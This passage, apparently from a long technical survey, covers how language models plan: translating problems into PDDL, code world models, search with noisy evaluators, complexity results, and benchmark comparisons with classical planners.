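Translating with NL2Plan was therefore worse than not translating. PDDLCoder did better than direct planning, but only with the critic. Without the critic, the model often left out the rule that a ring cannot be moved from under another ring, which the description did not state, and the planner then used the illegal move. Laule and colleagues ran each method once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, whereas PDDLCoder solved the largest one.

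Large problems are also hard to translate. One sentence can state that the even-numbered blocks among 10,000 form a single stack, but the problem file needs thousands of lines to express this. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) first tested models on long descriptions that listed every block, with the domain file supplied. Gemini 3 Flash translated these correctly for up to 100 blocks, although none of the three models they tested solved more than 20% of 30-block problems by planning directly. The weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B translated only 30% of the 100-block descriptions correctly. Among the Qwen outputs they analysed, 64% contained extra initial facts and 57% lacked part of the goal.

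In one study, the model was given short descriptions of large problems and wrote a program to print each problem file. Such a program can use a loop to place thousands of blocks as easily as ten. This method was more accurate than writing out the file directly in nearly all of the four domains tested, and the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same as problems grew.

### Programs inferred from experience

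An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have only a record of its actions and their results, with no description of the rules. In WorldCoder (2024), by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, a language model uses such a record to write a Python program. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the program defines the state variables, a transition function and a reward function. If the program contradicts a recorded step, the model revises it.

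*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), by Dainese and colleagues, uses Monte Carlo tree search to write the program. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the language model edits the code and the search selects the versions that best explain a fixed set of recorded transitions. Planning with the finished program takes little computation, but repeatedly writing and repairing it can take a lot. Other groups have since used such programs to play board games. *Code World Model* (2026) mentions work by Curtis and colleagues on programs that include probabilities, which could represent a parcel equally likely to be behind either door.

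Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, describes replay verification, the usual check on these programs. It runs the program on the recorded actions from the recorded initial state and compares every prediction with the recorded observation, without taking new actions in the environment. Any mismatch shows that the program needs revision, but a complete match doesn't establish that the program is correct beyond the finite record.

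Suppose an agent's only record comes from a building where it walked to the left door, read the label, walked to the right door, unlocked it and took the parcel. It could see the doors and the rooms, but not that the key had worn out. A model writes a program from this record with no variable for the key, so the rule for unlocking becomes:

```python
if s[door] == "locked":
    result.append(("unlock " + door, {**s, door: "open"}))
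```

This program reproduces all five recorded steps, because the agent never tried a second lock. In the next building, however, it makes guessing look better than reading a label. Its rules let the agent open the left door and, if the parcel is not there, walk to the right door and open that too. Guessing then takes three or five actions, or four on average, compared with 4.5 for reading the left label first. A planner that minimises the average number of actions will guess, and it will lose the parcel half the time. Replaying the steps would have revealed the error if the record had included the condition of the key.

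The agent can also check the program while it acts. A tool in Rodionov's software predicts the next observation, carries out one action, compares the result with the prediction, and abandons the rest of the plan at the first mismatch. Suppose the parcel in the second building is on the right. The agent unlocks the left door, finds the wrong room, walks to the right door and tries the lock. The program predicts that the door will open, but it stays locked, and the tool stops the plan. By then, the agent has already used up the key. Stopping prevents a loss only if the mismatch appears before the irreversible action.

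Rodionov's prompts never mentioned this tool, so the study's comparison of agents with and without executable world models does not measure how much the tool helps.

### Graphs of visited states

An agent can also plan from a graph of its own experience, in which each node is a situation it has met and each edge is an action it has tried, leading to the situation that followed. To return to an earlier situation, it searches the graph for the shortest path, and nobody has to write rules. Li and colleagues describe a related form for websites, the finite-state machine, in which a language model writes all the transitions in advance. A graph built from experience has no edges for untried actions, so the agent cannot use it to predict their results.

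It is hard to decide when two situations should share a node in the graph. Suppose that each node records only the agent's position, and that each building has a key that works only once. The agent unlocked the left door in one building and the right door in another. The graph now contains a path on which the agent unlocks both doors in a single visit. Every edge on that path records something that happened, but the graph has merged states where the key was unused with states where it was used. Recording the whole history of the episode would avoid this, but then no two nodes would ever match.

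*State-Centric Decision Process* argues that the right level of detail depends on the goal. An agent that has to fetch the parcel needs to consider the key, which an agent that only has to report what the labels say can ignore. Similarly, on a shopping site, an agent that has to buy something needs to distinguish situations that an agent writing a summary can treat as identical.

### Conditions that the agent writes for itself

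The system in that paper therefore has the agent write its own state descriptions for each task. Before it acts, a language model writes a chain of conditions that ends with the goal. In the example of the two doors, the chain might be that the agent knows where the parcel is, that the correct door is open, and that the agent has the parcel. The model chooses an action to meet the next condition, and a validator checks whether the new observation satisfies that condition. If it does, the system records the condition as a certified state. If it doesn't, the model tries another action for the same condition, and after a set number of failures it rewrites the rest of the chain.

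The validator checks a condition only after the agent acts. It can detect that the agent has opened the wrong door but cannot prevent the mistake, because the system does not separately predict what an action will do.

The paper reports better results than earlier methods without extra training on all five of its benchmarks, although some comparisons used different models. On 30 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school experiments, GPT-4 averaged 59.2 with this method and 47.9 with the best earlier one. The gap was larger on long tasks, where the scores were 50.4 and 34.8.

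The largest gain was on TravelPlanner, in which an agent arranges a trip within a budget and other constraints. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the method met all the requirements on 61.7% of tasks, compared with 15.0% for the best of five other methods using the same model. But much of the gain may have come from ordinary code that filtered the travel options beforehand, so that the model saw only those that met the official evaluator's constraints. The paper's estimates of how much each component contributes are also weak evidence, because they come from recalculating scores on recorded runs rather than running the agent again.

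Certified states are only as reliable as the validator that certifies them. On the paper's two question-answering benchmarks, the validator's approval of the goal matched the correctness of the final answer 79% of the time for HotpotQA and 60% for the harder MuSiQue. Inaccurate validation was also the main cause of failure in ScienceWorld.

Missing variables are a problem here too. The paper's proof that its records have the Markov property assumes that the environment's response depends on the past only through the latest certified state and the remaining conditions. This assumption fails at the two doors if no condition mentions the key, because the state of the key determines whether the next door will open.

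### Allowing only legal actions

Albinhassan and colleagues apply the rules while the model is still writing an action. Their agent works in simulated homes and sees only images from its own position. In the first phase, a model that handles both images and text explores the home, while a program collects the facts the task requires. The program accepts an object's reported location only if several views or a successful interaction support it. In the second phase, the agent uses these facts and PDDL rules to write a complete plan, without looking at the home again.

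A language model writes an action one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program sets a token's probability to zero if the token could not continue any action whose preconditions hold, then rescales the remaining probabilities. In the two-door problem, an agent in the hall could begin an action only with "walk". At the left door, it could also begin with "unlock". After the agent unlocked that door, the program would remove "key-fresh" from the state, and "unlock" would be unavailable for the rest of the plan.

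Every plan written this way obeys the rules but may still miss the goal, so the system runs Monte Carlo tree search over the tokens. Its selection rule resembles UCT, but gives a larger exploration bonus to tokens that have a higher probability under the language model. The system scores a plan that has not reached the goal by using standard planning formulas to estimate how much remains to be done.

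The tests used 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, two household simulators. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, the success rates were:

| Method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Choose each action directly from the current image | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Plan from the collected facts, without token limits or search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Add token limits only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Add search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
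| Add both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Either addition was enough in VirtualHome, where the differences between the last three rows are not statistically significant, but ALFWorld needed both. Successful plans in ALFWorld were longer, with up to 30 actions compared with at most eight in VirtualHome. With a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, the full system still solved 94.5% of the VirtualHome tasks and 90.3% of the ALFWorld tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, choosing actions directly from images, averaged 87.2% in VirtualHome and 55.0% in ALFWorld over three runs.

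The system had information that the direct agents lacked, because the researchers supplied the PDDL rules and a program converted each benchmark's goal into a formula. Once the first phase has produced an initial state, the second phase is an ordinary PDDL problem. Albinhassan and colleagues did not test a classical planner alone on that problem, so their results do not show whether the second phase needed a language model.

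Most of the remaining failures happened before planning began. In about 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks, the first phase missed a necessary object or recorded it in the wrong place. One typical cause was a small object that blended into its surroundings, such as a fork on a tabletop. In another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks, the state was usable but the plan did not reach the goal.

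## What theory says about errors and search

When the recorded state and the rules match the world exactly, a search over them can be complete, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists, and sound, meaning every plan it returns is valid. Breadth-first search is both on any problem with finitely many states. It examines every reachable state, so it cannot miss a goal, and it builds plans only from transitions that would also happen in the world. If it runs out of states without finding the goal, no plan exists.

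Soundness depends only on the world model and the goal test. If both are exact, a language model that proposes odd actions or misjudges a state can slow the search but cannot make it return an invalid plan. Completeness is easier to lose because the language model must propose every action that a plan might need and the search must keep the branch that leads to the goal. Tree of Thoughts is not complete because it keeps at most five partial solutions per level.

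Uniform-cost search also guarantees a lowest-cost plan, by always extending the lowest-cost path so far. Unlike A*, it needs no estimate of the remaining cost, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that better estimates generally make a search more efficient.

### The cost of a complete search

A state made of 30 yes-or-no facts can take more than a billion forms, and each additional fact doubles that number. According to teaching notes from the University of Basel, search takes polynomial time in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

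No cleverer method is likely to avoid this in general. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with input size, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

Checking whether a plan exists takes modest memory, even though the plan can be exponentially long. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so with 30 facts it has at most about a billion actions. To test whether a plan of that length leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible midpoint and test each half the same way. Each halving adds one state to store, so the program holds only about 30 states at a time, though it may take impractically long to run. Conversely, Bylander showed how to turn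 any computation that uses polynomial memory into a planning problem, with the machine's steps as actions.

Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even with full knowledge, no chance outcomes, and at most two preconditions and two effects per action. Helmert and Röger (2025) explain in *Computational Complexity of Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost is also PSPACE-complete.

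Some kinds of planning problem can be much easier than the general case. Bylander found a fast method for problems in which each action has a single effect and never requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified Blocksworld fits this description, and a planner can solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is still hard. Success on Blocksworld is therefore weak evidence about planning in general, especially if any valid plan counts.

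The theorem applies to language models as much as to classical planners because it is about the problem, whatever method is used to solve it. If a model answered every such question correctly with computation that grew only polynomially, then P, the class of problems with polynomial-time solutions, would equal PSPACE. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof that P differs from NP would also show that P differs from PSPACE, but whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

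In October 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by one of its models, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Many estimates of the minimum time needed to solve hard problems assume this hypothesis, but Bylander's theorem does not. The refutation does not provide a faster planner either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

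### How errors multiply

Suppose an agent must take 100 correct steps and gets each one right with probability 0.99. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now suppose a checker detects nine in ten errors, and the agent undoes each detected error and tries again. About one step in a thousand still has an undetected error, so the chance of finishing without one rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

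False alarms do little harm by comparison. If the checker also rejects one correct step in ten, the agent still finishes about 89% of the time, but it makes about 112 attempts instead of 101. Irreversible errors matter far more, because detecting them afterwards doesn't help. If half of the agent's errors can't be undone, like unlocking the wrong door, its completion rate falls from 90% to about 58%.

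These figures assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, whatever the task. Without that assumption, an average accuracy of 99% per step is a poor guide to how often an agent finishes a 100-step run. An agent with this average never finishes if it makes exactly one mistake in every run, but finishes 99% of the time if all its mistakes fall in one run out of a hundred. If the error rate is 0.1% per step on half the tasks and 1.9% on the other half, the agent finishes about 53% of the time, compared with 37% if every step had a 1% risk of error. The same problem arises when estimating pass^k from an average success rate.

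The benefit of checking also depends on the checker making different mistakes from the agent. If both rely on a record that doesn't track the key, the checker will approve a plan that uses the key twice, no matter how many times it runs. Retrying doesn't help either if the agent repeats the same mistake.

### Searching an inexact model

The chance of error also compounds inside a world model. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state are within e of the true ones in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If an action works 90% of the time and the model predicts 89%, the distance is 0.01.

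Consider one policy that runs for H steps, in the world and in the model. A run succeeds if it has reached the goal by the end, and a run that reaches the goal stays there. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two distributions over states overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It begins at 1, because both runs start in the same state, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of it. After H steps the overlap is at least (1 − e)^H. The two success probabilities can differ only by the part that does not overlap:

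error in predicted success ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ He

A planner also has to choose between policies. Write V for a policy's true success probability and M for the one the model predicts. Let b be the best policy in the world and c the policy that looks best in the model. Then:

V(b) ≤ M(b) + He ≤ M(c) + He ≤ V(c) + 2He

The middle step holds because c has the highest predicted success. The chosen policy therefore loses at most 2He. The loss reaches 2He only if the model both underrates the best policy and overrates the chosen one.

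With H = 50 and e = 0.01, 2He equals 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, because success rates can never differ by more than 100 percentage points. The sharper expression, 2 × (1 − 0.99^50), gives 0.79, so if the best policy succeeds 95% of the time, the chosen one might still succeed only 16% of the time.

The bound on prediction error for a single policy cannot be tightened. Lobel and Parr show this with a world in which an agent in a good state stays there forever, and a model in which the agent moves to a bad state with probability e at each step. If e is 0.01, the model predicts a 60.5% chance of still being in the good state after 50 steps, when the true chance is 100%.

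Tasks that give a reward at every step are more sensitive to the horizon, because an early error affects all the later rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an error bound that grows with the square of the effective horizon. Lobel and Parr's tighter bound for a fixed number of steps allows an error of about 10.5 points over 50 steps worth up to one point each, when e is 0.01. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how people train the model, because the bound itself cannot be tightened.

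But typical losses can be far smaller, because e is the model's worst error anywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the bound that averages the error over the situations the policy meets in the model. If that average is 0.001 in the example above, the predicted success is off by at most 5 percentage points, even if the model is badly wrong elsewhere. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about websites, where success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting a form, and errors about other pages may not matter.

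A planner also only needs to rank the options correctly, so a model that underrates every policy by 20 points still leads it to the best choice.

The program that omitted the key illustrates both the worst case and the average. It predicts almost every transition perfectly, but it is completely wrong about unlocking a second door, so e is 1 and the worst-case bound is useless. The program correctly predicts the success of a plan to read the label first, because that plan never reaches the faulty transition. A plan to guess reaches it half the time, so the program predicts certain success when the true chance is 50%. An error in a single transition can matter a great deal if it makes the search favor plans that may reach that transition, as this one did.

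### Choosing with a noisy evaluator

Suppose one in ten candidate actions is good, and an evaluator correctly judges 90% of the good candidates and 90% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones, so only half of the candidates it accepts are good.

If r is the proportion of good candidates and a is the evaluator's accuracy on both kinds, the proportion of accepted candidates that are good is:

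ra / (ra + (1 − r)(1 − a))

| Good candidates proposed | Good among those accepted, 90% accuracy | Good among those accepted, 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |

The same evaluator can therefore work very well with a strong proposer and be nearly useless with a weak one. Raising the proportion of good choices from 10% to 50% helps a lot when the agent makes a single choice, but an agent that needs five good choices in a row would still succeed only about 3% of the time. A second check with the same accuracy would raise the 50% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. Asking the same model twice may add much less, because it may misjudge the same candidates both times.

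Many searches rank candidates by score instead of accepting or rejecting them. *GLIDE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for its own scoring method, assuming that a score is a noisy but order-preserving measure of a step's usefulness. Under that assumption, the chance of ranking two steps in the wrong order falls exponentially with the square of the difference in their usefulness. Such an evaluator rarely ranks a terrible step above an excellent one, but it often misorders steps of similar quality.

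A wider search makes the evaluator more likely to overrate at least one candidate by a large margin. Suppose 1,000 plans all deserve a score of 0.5, and the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score averages about 0.65 among ten of these plans and about 0.82 among all 1,000, an increase due entirely to error.

Wider search need not do harm in that example, since every plan is equally good. It does harm when a few bad candidates receive higher scores than any good one. Zhu and colleagues warn, for instance, that a language model used as a judge may give high scores to fluent but incorrect steps. Suppose that one candidate in ten is good and scores 0.9, one in a thousand is a deceptive failure that scores 1, and the rest score less than 0.9. If the search always takes the highest score, its chance of choosing a good candidate is:

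| Candidates examined | Chance of choosing a good one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 93% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

At first, adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good. Beyond about 44 candidates, the growing risk of including a bad one that looks good outweighs this benefit. Experiments with language models have also found that performance declines at large search budgets, and that tree search brings little benefit when the evaluator is less than about 90% accurate.

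If a program can run each completed plan and reject every failure, a deceptive candidate only wastes the time needed to test it, and examining more candidates can't lower the chance of success. A wide search is therefore much safer for a puzzle with a checkable answer than for a website where a language model has to judge whether a task is complete.

### Do capable agents already contain a world model?

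Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent must learn how its environment works, so it cannot avoid the problems of building a separate model by acting without any model. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can see the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

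The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's success probability must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

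√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof derives these estimates from a series of choices the agent makes between two goals. Suppose that a lock opens 70% of the time and relocks itself afterwards. The agent can either take action A first and then see the lock open at most k times in 100 tries, or take action B first and then see it open more than k times. A capable agent takes action B when k is 50 and action A when k is 90. It switches near 70, so an experimenter can estimate the probability from the agent's choices alone, without looking inside the agent. The proof uses only a small set of such goals, although the theorem assumes competence at all of them.

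In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also prove that the result does not hold for agents whose goals involve only the next state. Such an agent can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

The premise is hard to meet. Lu and colleagues prove that an agent must exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate at some depth if its policy is deterministic, depends only on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal. They propose certifying one transition at a time, which gives a tighter bound when the agent does well on the relevant goals. But their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it suits a test environment whose rules are already known.

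The original theorem does not cover the two-door problem, because the agent cannot return to a state with a fresh key and cannot see where the parcel is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to hidden states and randomised agents when δ is below one half, but still requires that every state be reachable from every other. The goals in that paper also refer to the true state, so an agent may achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

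For language agents, it also matters where the information is stored. The proofs extract a model by giving the agent different goals and comparing its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told their goal and see only their own history. Any knowledge of the world they need must then be in their memory of that history.

None of this implies that a capable agent needs an external world model. Under the theorem, the agent's choices contain the information in a model whatever its architecture, even if it is a single network that maps observations and goals to actions. Richens and colleagues argue that because learning a model is unavoidable, designers have more reason to build one explicitly. Their argument is about efficiency and inspection, and the theorem does not show that an explicit model would improve the agent's choices.

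The theorem also doesn't make an external model redundant. As Richens and colleagues point out, it does not show that the agent uses the encoded model to plan. The encoded model may also be too inaccurate for a long search. For a transition with even odds and an agent with δ = 0.1, competence at goals of depth 100 guarantees an estimate of the transition probability only to within 7.5 percentage points. Keeping He (the number of steps times the error per step) at 0.1 over 50 steps would require an error of 0.2 percentage points. Guaranteeing that would require competence at goals of depth about 139,000.

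## Tests on fully specified planning problems

In the most direct test of planning, a language model receives everything a classical planner would need: the rules, the initial state and the goal, usually as PDDL files. The model writes a complete plan, and a standard plan checker such as VAL then tests whether the plan is valid. Grading needs no human judgement, and researchers can generate new problems of almost any size.

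This design tests whether a model can find a valid sequence of actions when it already has the rules and all the facts it needs. In the two-door problem, the files would include the parcel's location, so the model would never need to read a label. The checker also rejects a bad plan before anyone acts on it. A high score therefore doesn't show how well the model plans while acting. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested both approaches, GPT-4o solved nearly twice as many tasks by writing full plans as by acting.

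### Early failures and external checkers

Valmeekam (2022) pointed out in *PlanBench* that most claims about planning in language models came from common-sense tasks, where a model might recall a familiar plan instead of working one out. PlanBench instead uses the kinds of problems found in the International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners. One variant, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives the actions and objects misleading names. Renaming doesn't affect classical planners, which treat names as arbitrary labels.

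Early language models did much worse on Blocksworld problems when the names of actions and predicates were disguised, as in the Mystery version. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that Claude 3 Opus, the best of six models on ordinary Blocksworld, solved 59.3% of 600 problems without a worked example. It solved none of the Mystery versions. The highest score on those was 4.3%, by GPT-4 with an example.

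Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving approximate plans from memory. They also argued more generally that a system that takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the question, cannot be doing principled reasoning. This argument is weaker against newer models that write long reasoning before they answer, because they can generate more tokens for harder problems.

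In the proposed LLM-Modulo design, a model suggests plans and external checkers test them. If a checker finds a fault, the program reports it to the model, which tries again. The system returns only plans that pass, so it is sound if the checkers are. It is complete only if the model eventually proposes a valid plan for every solvable problem. The checkers had to be external because the models were poor at checking their own work. On graph-colouring puzzles, GPT-4 did worse when it reviewed its own answers, because it rejected correct ones.

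In the group's 2023 experiments with GPT-4, the strongest model it tested, up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL raised success to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a package-delivery domain. On Mystery Blocksworld, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on travel and scheduling tasks with up to ten rounds. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4% to 40.0% at planning trips between cities, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 4.4% to 25.0% on TravelPlanner. Without the checkers, which were the benchmarks' own grading code, the models got only one attempt, so the gains reflect both feedback and extra attempts. On the hardest trips, with ten cities, GPT-4o still solved only 6 of 200 tasks.

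### Newer models against classical planners

The 2026 comparison by Corrêa and colleagues used much larger problems than PlanBench, whose Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Its own Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training.

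Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and any plan that VAL accepted counted, however long. The three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows the number of tasks solved by the best of them, Scorpion Maidu, and by two of the language models:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names obfuscated |
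|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Run an elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes through a maze | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
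| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by truck | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The other two planners solved 227 and 204 tasks. Among the older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, with one attempt at each task, so the two are best treated as roughly equal. All of these models are older than the strongest systems of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what the best models can now do.

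The differences within domains are much larger than the overall lead. In Spanner, a man walks along a one-way path, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once, so he reaches a dead end if he leaves too many behind. He can solve every task by picking up spanners until he has one for each nut. A model that finds this rule needs no search. Many planners, by contrast, guide their search with an estimate that ignores the facts an action makes false, so under that estimate a single spanner could tighten every nut.

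Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than all three planners in Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic. Miconic is conceptually easy, and the planners solved every Miconic task. But a task can have 470 passengers. Each must board and leave, which takes at least 940 actions in total, and a single inapplicable action makes the plan invalid. Length may explain some of the failures, although GPT-5 wrote one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 actions. If errors were independent, a model would need an error rate of about 0.04% per action to have an even chance of completing a plan that long.

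Sokoban is hard because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the goal unreachable, and no simple strategy solves every maze efficiently.

### Disguised domains

Corrêa and colleagues made the obfuscated versions by replacing every name with a random string. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer of these tasks than of the originals, DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini also produced much longer reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

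Gemini's reasoning text shows that it regularly identified four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from the structure of their rules, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. It never identified the other four. With the domains disguised, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had kept its score high, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not recognise. A model's written reasoning may not mention everything that influences its answer, but memory of particular domains alone does not easily explain this pattern.

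### Code that a model writes once per domain

A language model can also help a classical planner by writing its heuristic, the function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write Python heuristics for the same eight domains. Each model wrote 25 versions per domain, and a program kept the one that solved the most training tasks. A best-first search then used that heuristic on larger tasks. Because the search uses the exact rules, every plan it finds is valid.

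With DeepSeek-R1's heuristics, the search solved 373 of 720 tasks. FF, a widely used general heuristic, solved 243 in the same planner. The best of six traditional heuristics solved only 324, even though it ran in Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++. Generating DeepSeek-R1's heuristics cost about $0.77 per domain, and solving further tasks needed no more model calls.

The 2026 comparison also tested DeepSeek-R1, which solved 44% of tasks by writing plans directly. The search with its heuristics solved 52%. The two sets of tasks were different but came from the same domains and covered similar sizes, so the results are roughly comparable. Even with a single model, the better method depends on the domain. In Miconic, the heuristics solved every task and direct planning solved 60%, while in Childsnack, direct planning solved 73% and the heuristics only 24%.

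In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics good enough to make search unnecessary. Their planner uses hill climbing, which always moves to a state with a lower heuristic estimate and never backtracks. This works if the heuristic is "direct", meaning that every non-goal state the planner can reach by such moves has another improving move, and no improving move leads to a dead end.

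A program tests this property on small training tasks and sends the model the first state where the property fails. In one Blocksworld task, for example, two blocks had to swap places. The model's first heuristic estimated four remaining actions at the start but five after either block was lifted, so hill climbing could not start. The repaired heuristic accounted for each block being in the other's way and raised the starting estimate to six, which made lifting a block an improvement.

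The repaired heuristics solved an average of 623 of 900 test tasks within five minutes each. The earlier method of choosing among 25 versions solved 573 with the same model and a full search, and FF solved 298. When the program reported only which training tasks had failed, hill climbing solved 412, so the specific counterexamples mattered. Only one of 2,700 test runs got stuck, and the other failed runs reached the time limit. The repaired heuristics solved 30 of 90 Sokoban tasks, about the same as FF.

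*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to problems with numerical quantities, including problems that are hard to express in PDDL. Its search matches leading numeric planners in many cases.

A model can write a program that produces plans for a whole domain without search. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had models write a strategy in pseudocode, correct it on sample tasks and then turn it into Python. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs solved 79% of tasks on average across 17 domains, at a total cost of about $5.50. A classical planner using FF solved 98% in up to 30 minutes per task. But on tasks that both solved, the best programs were faster than the planner 97% of the time, and their plans were 1.1 times as long on average.

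These programs are not guaranteed to be correct in general, so Stein and colleagues read the GPT-4o and DeepSeek programs that solved every test task in a domain. They concluded that these programs would solve any task, of any size, that the domain's problem generator could produce.

Stein and colleagues also tested whether names had to be familiar or only meaningful. They rewrote seven domains with new stories, turning a ferry that carries cars into a squirrel that carries nuts. GPT-4o's programs solved 76% of tasks on average in both the original and the rewritten versions, but only 35% when the names were generic labels such as "action_1". The model needed names that suggested how the world worked, but they did not have to be the ones in its training data. *GenePlan* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to evolve planning programs over many versions, also reports much worse results without meaningful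 names. With them, its programs scored 0.91 on a measure of plan quality that gives unsolved tasks zero, close to Fast Downward's 0.93.

### Generating the PDDL from text

When a problem is described in ordinary language, a model can either plan directly or write PDDL for a classical planner. Laule and colleagues tested both approaches with DeepSeek v4 Flash on 106 problems, and their PDDL-writing system, PDDLCoder, solved 16 more than direct planning did. Most of the gain came from one domain, Satellite, where PDDLCoder solved 34 of 36 problems and direct planning solved 20. Across the other three domains, PDDLCoder solved 61 of 70 problems and direct planning solved 59.

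PDDLCoder also used about 173,000 input tokens and 33,000 output tokens per problem, while direct planning used 2,500 and 7,400. Its results depended heavily on the model. It solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31B, 11 with Qwen 3.6 35B, and none with Llama 4 Scout, which rarely produced valid PDDL.

Tests on small models can overstate the advantage of translating problems for a planner over solving them directly. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was far better at translating large Blocksworld problems than at solving them directly. But Gemini 3.1 Pro directly solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld tasks from a set with up to 477 blocks, although it received them in PDDL instead of words. Jiang and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if the model's file exactly matched the correct one, because their classical planner ran out of time on larger problems. Their result for large problems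 therefore shows that the model can translate them, but not that the complete system can solve them.

Their study also found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B mistranslated most of the 100-block descriptions in one pass but translated all of them correctly when a program gave it one sentence at a time.

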